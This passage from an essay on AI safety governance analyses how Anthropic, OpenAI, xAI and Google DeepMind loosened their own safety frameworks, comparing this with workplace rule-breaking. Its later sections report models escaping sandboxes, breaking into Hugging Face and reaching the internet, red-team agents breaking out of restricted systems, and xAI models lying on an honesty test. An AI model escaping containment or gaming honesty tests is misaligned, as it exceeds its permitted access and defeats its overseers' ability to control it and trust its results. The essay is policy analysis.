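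Their remaining worry is that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". It is hard to establish how Anthropic's change has affected other companies' behaviour. It cannot explain the changes at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind described next, because all three made them before Anthropic published version 3.0.

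### OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, "a living document", the same phrase Anthropic used for its own policy. OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. But version 2 also let OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described this provision as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

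The clause works much like the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, describes the danger of such clauses. If one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others, so all of them could lower their standards without breaking their own rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, however, that thresholds that take no account of rivals could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

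The same OpenAI revision narrowed the framework in one place and extended it in another. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the revision's attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) while staff use a model inside the company, which the old version had covered in a single sentence. The reviewer still called the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate" because it included little about how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

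xAI, which makes the Grok models, explained even less. In February 2025 it committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards by attacking them. The version of August 2025 contains no such commitment, and says only that xAI "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The company had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, and this too became something it may do. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

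xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, a month before the final version, scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have dropped the thresholds because its model had passed them, or because it found that it had set them badly. It did not say why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

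Google DeepMind mostly loosened the details of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 named the three internal councils that would review decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". A threshold for AI research used to mention doubling the pace of 2020–2024 and now refers to "historical rates". Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 also allows the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

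Stelling and colleagues note that a company making such edits may have simplified its public text while strengthening what it does internally, or may have learned that the original commitment was a poor one. They complain that without a list of changes and reasons, nobody outside the company can tell whether either is true. They cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that a company can explain its changes.

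### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that low scores are at least partly a matter of choice.

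The scores measure whether a framework includes a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the third-placed framework, from G42 of the United Arab Emirates. More importantly, Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment, so the highest-scoring framework was already missing most of what the reviewers looked for before Anthropic loosened it.

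The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index takes version 3.0 into account. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade, a B−, although one of the experts blamed version 3.0 for damaging every company's framework. OpenAI's framework got a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The other four companies had not published a framework.

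The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause alone. Reviewers traced this to the frameworks' shared allowance for developers to apply their rules less strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a general slowdown, but neither has offered to go first, and both would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

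Some revisions expanded or clarified the frameworks. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta with giving more detail about how it identifies risks and how they might unfold. Stelling and colleagues had noted that Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of the risk areas they suggested, even though it had made several of its definitions vaguer. A framework can grow in scope while its individual promises get weaker, and a single grade doesn't show this.

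How bad the loosening is depends partly on what the frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues argue that vague and changeable wording may be appropriate if a framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, but that it defeats the purpose if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. This resembles the dispute over whether workplace rules are guidance or limits. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks now suit learning better than accountability, while legislators increasingly rely on them for accountability.

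The law has also led companies to split their commitments between documents. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go further. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with two documents can loosen the voluntary one without changing the one it wrote to comply with the law.

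### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and would involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The reasons were the break-in and the possibility that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

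OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It then required monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. Safety researchers would recognise this kind of repair, in which a failure exposes a gap and the company closes it. The repair made the company's work slower and more expensive, whereas removing a pause commitment makes the work easier to continue.

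OpenAI's written framework changed more slowly than its practice. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, declared Astra the company's first Critical model but still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear operators use, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

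OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It was also training its frontier models without live internet access, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These practices are stricter than before, but some oversight remains optional, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its judgements.

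OpenAI also appears to have weakened a promise within a few months of making it. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it may yet go further.

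Two pauses that autumn also give some evidence on whether a company can realistically pause alone. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that cites TechCrunch.

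Both companies paused after weakening their pledges to do so, so a developer can evidently stop for a while without a rule that forces it to. But these pauses lasted days and weeks, far short of the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. OpenAI says that even its short halt hurt its competitive position. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in December Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited the halt in a proposal for common industry standards, so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February to explain why it would no longer promise to pause alone.

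## Is changing your own rule the same act as breaking someone else's?

By its own account, Anthropic replaced its old policy before reaching the point where that policy would have required a pause. A mechanic who finds a rule unworkable can't replace it, because the rule belongs to somebody else and still applies after the mechanic breaks it. In one respect Anthropic's conduct looks better than the mechanic's, since it acted openly and followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the people who removed the commitment were the same people it constrained.

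### A standard that stays and a standard that moves

*The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) describes a mechanic at a Dutch coke factory who had already carried his fire hose and extinguishers to the next oven when he remembered that two bolts on the last one still needed grinding. Bringing the equipment back would have taken another half hour, so he told a colleague to keep watch and ground the bolts without it. The rule on fire equipment had not changed, so anyone who found out could compare what he did with what the rule required. He wanted a lookout because he knew this.

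An executive can change the rule that the company's conduct is judged against. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its safety policy and reported that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The change was probably sensible, but it meant that a five-month gap between tests, which would have been a clear breach in September 2024, would usually have been compliant by the end of October.

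The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records two more changes of this kind. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it widened the list of thieves those safeguards did not have to stop. The list had explicitly named only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and it now covered all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get round a model's refusals than to steal the model. This may well be right, but the change still left an auditor checking the company's security against its policy with fewer kinds of thief to consider.

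Reason's classification of conduct in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* works only if the rule does not change. It depends first on whether a good rule, a bad rule or no rule covered the task. Departing from a good rule is incorrect even when it is satisfying, but departing from a bad one can be correct. An executive who rewrites the rule can turn a violation into compliance while the conduct and the danger stay the same.

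Anthropic's internal checks have the same limitation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. These checks all compare conduct with the current policy, so an employee who thinks the company was wrong to weaken the policy has no noncompliance to report.

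Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online, though, some with the changes marked, so anyone can compare the company's conduct with the standard it dropped. Some revisions also tighten the policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also seems to see the danger in loosening its own commitments, because it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap simply because it can't reach it. This is a soft rule about changing rules, and it covers the Roadmap rather than the policy.

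### What do executives know that the rule's author did not?

One reason to excuse operators is that they know things the rule's author doesn't. Mascini cites a study of electricians who worked on high-voltage power lines and deliberately left off some of their protective equipment. Wearing all of it made it harder to see their surroundings and slowed them down when they had to step in, so leaving some off kept them in control of a very dangerous job. Their managers called this foolhardy.

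An AI company such as Anthropic can't quite argue that a distant head office wrote its rules without knowing the work, because the people who write the rules and the people who follow them usually work in the same organisation.

By 2026, Anthropic had spent over two years trying to apply its policy and had learned some things it could only have learned by trying. It found that a fixed testing method can go out of date when researchers find a better one. It had also required its teams to test with a safety margin, so that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale, but found that the science of testing could not predict such margins with any confidence. Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, reports that people inside the company disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. On one reading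 it was achievable but not ambitious, and on another it was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Operators often find faults of this sort in procedures, and these faults are good reasons to rewrite the parts about testing and security.

They are weaker reasons to drop the commitment to pause. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to put in place alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by then. The new information was that the help had not come, and anyone following the politics of AI could see that as well as Anthropic's executives could.

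Executives know how long the security work would take and what it would displace. That knowledge deserves some weight, but it is mostly about how a pause would harm the company, and the company always knew that a pause would do it some harm. An operator's local knowledge is most persuasive when it shows that the rule makes the job more dangerous. Anthropic does claim that pausing alone would increase the danger, but this depends on a forecast of what its rivals would do, and its executives have no special knowledge of that.

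### Who received the promise?

If Ana promises to lend Ben her car on Saturday, Ben can release her from the promise, but she can't release herself by deciding that she needs the car. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, but most accept something like this. They also accept exceptions, such as when keeping the promise becomes impossible or when Ana said from the start that she might change her mind. By contrast, a company can usually change an internal rule, such as its travel policy, without anyone's permission, because it made the rule for its own use.

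Anthropic's policy resembles both an internal rule and a public commitment. It governs how staff develop and release models, but the first version also stated that "we commit to pause" scaling or delay release whenever the company could not meet the relevant safety procedures. Anthropic described the next version, in October 2024, as keeping that commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic itself describes the earlier policy as a commitment to bring risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is somewhat stronger than the old text supports, because the old text made an exception for reckless rivals.

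The commitment had several audiences. The public is the broadest and the hardest to ask for a release from it, since nobody can speak for the public. Employees, recruits, and the governments that Anthropic hoped would build on its example are easier to identify.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi collects evidence that people outside Anthropic took the commitment as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not go to the Sirens. When someone complained online that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that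 the company would never move them.

A broken promise does more harm when people have planned around it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected that the commitments had also helped with investors but could not confirm it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the policy played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the earlier idea that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI. He also accepted that the early text and many employees' statements, including his own, had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement. He disagreed about regulation, saying that the aim had been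 to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked. He would not discuss fundraising.

Thomas had little to gain from these admissions, so they are good evidence that some people relied on the promise. It's much less clear how many did, or how differently they would have acted without it. Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made important plans because of it.

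The main defence is that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the text, which Zvi concedes is technically true. Thomas adds that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. On this view, Anthropic's promise included the power to change it, and the company used that power.

It is hard to say how far that power extended. The critics think it did not cover dropping the pause commitment. They expected Anthropic to adjust thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between them. Zvi adds that the first version set a much higher bar for altering commitments than the one Anthropic eventually applied. Karnofsky thinks the pause commitment was open to revision like the rest of the policy. He had worked on other projects that ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch, and he expected the same of a completely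 new kind of policy. He also denies that Anthropic could revise it whenever it liked, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. But a delay inside the company does not show that people outside it consented.

Another problem is that, according to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and could see drafts close to the final text at least three months before the public could. Between that early discussion and the release of version 3.0, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both of which still had the pause commitment. Discussing a change is different from deciding on it, and the board approved this one only shortly before the announcement. Still, a company that thinks it might drop a commitment ought to tell the people relying on it before the decision is final.

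Neither Zvi nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should now pause just because it said it would, though Habryka would like it to stop scaling for other reasons. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, but he also thinks people who break promises should answer for it. Zvi thanks the company for announcing the change early but objects to it still using the word "committed" for plans it may drop. He thinks "intending" would be more accurate.

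This is a problem for the analogy, which combines repairing the rule with withholding blame. The critics accept that Anthropic needed to change the policy but still think it owes something to those who relied on the old one. That seems right. Ana may have an excellent reason to keep the car, and Ben may agree, but she still owes him an apology and perhaps taxi fare.

### Would a comparable company have done the same?

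Safety managers who follow just culture decide blame differently, by separating honest error and forced deviation from recklessness. A manager first asks whether the person meant to cause harm, and then whether they knowingly broke a rule. If they knowingly broke one, the manager asks whether the rule was available, clear, workable and correct. The person may have been reckless if the rule met all four conditions; otherwise, the system forced the violation.

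Anthropic's old commitment does badly on these questions. The company had never fully written the safeguards for its higher levels, and Karnofsky did not think it could meet them in time without stopping. An operator given a rule this badly written would have a strong defence for breaking it, but Anthropic wrote this rule itself.

Reason also proposed the substitution test, in which a manager imagines replacing the person with a peer of similar training and experience. If the peer would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person will do it too. Reason meant the test for people who did not knowingly break a rule, so applying it to a deliberate decision goes beyond its intended use.

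His account of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows how the test is useful. The ferry left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized just outside the harbour. Only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced jobs. The captain could not see whether the doors were shut, and under the ship's system he assumed they were unless told otherwise. Management had refused a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the cost, although the lights it later fitted to its other ferries cost a few hundred pounds each. Most captains in that position would probably have sailed, so the test takes some of the blame off the captain, but not off the managers who refused the warning lights.

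Rival AI companies would probably also loosen their commitments under similar conditions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made allowances for competitors' conduct before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. If most developers would do the same, the cause is probably the race between them, and replacing one company's executives would change little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so the company's promises already depend partly on what its peers do.

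But passing the test means less for an AI executive than for a ferry captain. A replacement captain would have the same doors and the same missing lights, which don't depend on who is in command. The executives of leading AI companies create the conditions the others face. Each cites pressure from the rest, so if the test excuses each of them in turn, it excuses everyone who created the pressure. The companies also watch and copy each other, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had decided independently.

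It is also hard to decide who counts as an executive's peer. People who would rather stop than race are unlikely to be running a leading AI company, so comparing an executive only with others who run one leaves out most people who would have acted differently. A nuclear regulator or a hospital's chief executive might choose differently, but it isn't obvious that either is a peer.

Mascini mentions a mine collapse in Austria that killed ten workers. The manager, who had ignored safety measures for years, told the court that the owner wanted higher profits, and Mascini accepts that this made it harder for him to follow the rules. The owner could not have used that defence. Executives at AI companies are somewhere between the manager and the owner. They answer to investors and can't control their rivals, but they decide how fast to build, what to say in public and which laws to support. In April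 2026, Zvi complained that Anthropic's leaders were blaming a lack of government action after years of not saying plainly that they wanted it. Anthropic has endorsed the option of a general slowdown, which partly answers him. An executive who cites the race as an excuse should at least be trying to change it.

### When is a rule-breaker to blame?

Mascini's study gives the best evidence here on how blame works in practice, because he judged violations by the risk people were taking when they acted, without waiting for an accident. Investigators who start from a disaster tend to overestimate how easily people could have avoided it. In Mascini's view, people deserve blame when they deliberately take a risk they are free to avoid.

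The coke factory had about 270 permanent staff. Its managers volunteered for the study to find out why their accident rate had stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. Mascini spent a month following work shifts in 1995, and returned in 1998 to collect 104 questionnaires and interview 69 people. He found three reasons for breaking rules.

Some people, like the mechanic with the two bolts, broke a rule because following it was too much trouble. Mascini thinks they deserve blame and that punishment can work on them.

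Others faced a dilemma. An inspector said that during a breakdown he could start welding within ten minutes, without the permit and fire extinguishers the same job required on an ordinary weekday. Another worker refused to let a crane lower him into a seven-metre tank in a container meant for scaffold pipes. His supervisor went down instead and afterwards kept reminding him that it had worked. Mascini thinks people deserve less blame the harder it is for them to comply.

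Workers most commonly broke a rule because they thought it was foolish or "impossible". A repairman would have needed half an hour to collect a form and the right equipment for a welding job of two or three minutes, so he used a fire hose that was already there. These workers did not believe they were taking a risk. Sometimes they were right, as the electricians seem to have been, and Mascini says such people may deserve praise. At other times they had got used to the danger.

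Anthropic's stated reasons combine a dilemma with an impossible rule. It says rivals would punish it for pausing and that a pause might make the world less safe. The case also mildly resembles the mechanic's. Karnofsky wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", and he thinks commitments that ignore this pain end up reducing risk less. That position is reasonable, but a company that holds it will find some rules too much trouble.

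Mascini's managers are a closer match than his mechanics, because they enforced the rules and sometimes had to follow them too. They often saw danger when their subordinates broke a rule but not when they broke it themselves. A shipping supervisor always told his workers to shut off the gas before a certain job. When he did the job himself he sometimes left it on, because he reckoned he had twenty minutes before the gas came back and would know what to do if it came early. One possible explanation, according to Mascini, is that people feel safer when they are in control, though the supervisor may also have been right about the risk.

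Anthropic's argument for staying in the race has the same form, since it depends on the company being more careful than whoever would overtake it. But the shipping supervisor was just as confident in himself, and Mascini could not tell from that confidence whether the job was safe.

Caring about safety doesn't settle the matter either. When the factory's staff scored eight goals out of five, healthy and safe production averaged 4.6 and maximum profit 2.3, yet they still broke safety rules regularly. Zvi does not doubt that Anthropic and Karnofsky care about safety, but he objects that outsiders now have to trust their judgement because the rule that might have overridden it is gone.

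## Do executives face the same pressures as operators?

Mascini argues that the harder a rule is to follow, the less blame people deserve for breaking it. By that reasoning, how much blame AI executives deserve for loosening a safety commitment depends on how hard competition makes it to keep. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The quotation appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a commentary from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

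### A late job and a race

Operators usually face pressure from inside the workplace. A supervisor wants the plant running by the end of the shift, or a strike has left a backlog, as on Statfjord B. For AI executives, the pressure comes from rivals who may release a better model first and from the investors who pay for training. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and computing suppliers will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of returns. If they are right, even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like one that only wants profit. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. Companies have since loosened their policies, though that alone doesn't show that investors asked for it.

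Operators often have minutes to decide, like Mascini's inspector facing a breakdown, but Anthropic did not change its policy in haste. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and the company published it a year later. In between, he collected private feedback on drafts and had time to consider alternatives, such as keeping the old commitment until the company needed the exception for rivals.

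Karnofsky thought even a year was too long, because he believed the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day. He also feared that a last-minute change would teach other developers to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. That is a fair reason for deciding early. An operator who complained about a bad procedure a year before it mattered would also be acting responsibly, but someone else would decide whether to change it.

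The two groups also gain different things. A mechanic who skips a check finishes sooner and perhaps earns the supervisor's good opinion, but most of the financial gain goes to the company. An executive who owns shares gains much more directly. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A large gain doesn't prove a bad motive, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the executive's own word that the company had no choice.

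The biggest difference is that executives have more power to change the pressures they face. An operator can refuse to start a job but can't hire another electrician or move the restart date. Executives can add staff and move deadlines within their own company, though they can't control their rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies use competition to improve the others. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some safety practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is his account of his own strategy, but if it is even partly right, executives can change what their competitors compete over.

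Amodei admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A rival company's executive who reads that estimate will feel the same pressure that Anthropic's executives say they feel.

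Gallagher writes that companies weaken their commitments as a predictable result of writing their own rules and judging their own performance, not because the people involved are negligent. Safety researchers say much the same about operators. But unlike operators, AI executives design a good part of the system they work in.

### When a finding costs too much

Karnofsky's most useful evidence is about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which he thought could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

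A severe consequence can change what a company concludes from the same test results. Suppose the tests leave a company unsure whether a new model has crossed a threshold, and it rates the harm to itself of missing a real crossing at 10. If declaring a crossing only means adding some filters, a harm of 2, the company does better to declare whenever the chance of a real crossing is above 20%. If declaring means stopping work, a harm of 9, it does better to declare only when the chance is above 90%. At a 50% chance, it would declare a crossing in the first case but not in the second.

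Staff decide which results to count, whether to run one more test, and how long to wait for a laboratory trial. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can favour the answer that costs the company less, even if nobody lies or calculates the savings.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it later called a reasonable cost. This fits the theory that companies take precautions when the cost is low, but it is only weak support, because a careful company might have done the same at a higher cost.

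Workers similarly make inaccurate records when a system doesn't allow accurate ones. The permit on Statfjord B contained the plan from a finished job, and Dekker's aircraft mechanics signed that they had followed procedures they had in fact adapted. In both cases the paperwork satisfied the rule but gave the next reader false information.

A mechanic's false signature is easier to catch, though, than a lenient evaluation of an AI model, because someone can inspect the bolt. Evaluators have to rely on ambiguous tests to judge whether a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, and there may be nothing as concrete to check their judgement against. Evaluators who give their employer the benefit of the doubt may also sincerely believe they are being fair, whereas mechanics usually know when they have signed for work they didn't do as written.

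The xAI case that Gallagher describes shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has made its model more honest or only trained it to pass a test. In August 2025 xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI could have reached that score by training the model to pass the test or by making it somewhat more honest.

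Karnofsky may be right that the pressure led to no unreasonable calls, but an insider would find it hard to notice a slight bias in judgements he shared with his colleagues. He is also one person at one company, and he led the work on the new policy, using the pressure as one of his arguments for it. Still, few employees volunteer that their company had a strong motive to understate its models' dangers, so he is more believable about the pressure than about its lack of effect.

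His testimony also leaves open what to do. Karnofsky's answer was to remove the consequence, and he expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write now that a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. Safety managers reason the same way when they promise not to punish workers who report mistakes. But some pressure remains, because Anthropic's customers, regulators and shareholders would react badly to news that its model was dangerous. A finding with no fixed consequence may also change little. Gallagher takes the same testimony as evidence that companies shouldn't set the standards or judge themselves against them. One could keep the pause and leave the judgement to outside evaluators who would lose nothing from it.

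### Two games between rivals

Executives often say that they would keep a commitment if everyone else did. Whether an agreement could solve their problem depends on what their rivals want. Two small games with invented numbers illustrate this. Companies A and B each choose whether to keep a safety commitment or loosen it. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher is better.

| | Game one | Game two |
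|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A keeps, B loosens | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| A loosens, B keeps | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both loosen | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

In game one, if B keeps its commitment, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by loosening. If B loosens, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by loosening. So A does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same goes for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both loosen and get 1 each, but they would get 3 each if they had an agreement to keep their commitments that both could trust.

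Game two changes only two of B's payoffs. Each company still does better by loosening its commitments, whatever the other does. But an agreement to keep them would now raise A's payoff from 1 to 3 and lower B's from 3 to 2, so B has no reason to sign. B might be a company slightly behind the leader that thinks the dangers are exaggerated, or that expects to win an open race.

The difference also affects whether threats work. If the companies play game one repeatedly, A can promise to keep its commitment as long as B does and threaten to loosen if B loosens. A's loosening would hurt B. In game two the same threat wouldn't deter B, because B prefers the outcome in which both loosen. Promises to match a rival's safeguards, like the one in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, can therefore build cooperation in the first game but not in the second.

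A payment or a fine could still work in game two. If the payoffs were money, A could pay B between 1 and 2 to accept an agreement, and both would gain. A government could also fine any company that loosened its commitments. With a fine of more than 2, A would keep its commitment whatever B did, and B would then do better by keeping its own. In game one, a fine of just over 1 would be enough. The fine doesn't need B's consent, but it would leave B worse off in game two, so B would probably lobby against the law.

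Karnofsky strongly believes that the present race is not a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. This doesn't by itself distinguish the two games, because B gets 4 in both when A holds back alone. The important question is whether B would accept a deal that bound everyone, and Karnofsky doubts it. He doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, and he finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. He chose not to name the companies, so readers can't check the claim. He allows that the situation could change.

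Some of what executives said later in 2026 looks more like game one. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards, and Amodei asked for laws that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety improved to match. If they mean it, their companies would prefer everyone to hold back. But a company that expects its rivals to refuse can praise an agreement without giving anything up.

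Two companies willing to slow down may not be enough either. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to find out whether China would slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If China refused, the pause would have used up some of the American lead, but without a pause nobody may ever learn whether China was willing to slow down.

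### Companies that slowed down anyway

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down on their own, though perhaps not significantly.

OpenAI went first. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for testing, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. (This was the model that broke into Hugging Face.)

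OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September after a second escape, and during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October. So the pause did more than signal concern, because OpenAI used it to find and fix flaws that would have existed anyway.

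On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished model costs more than starting the next one late, since the company has already paid for the training.

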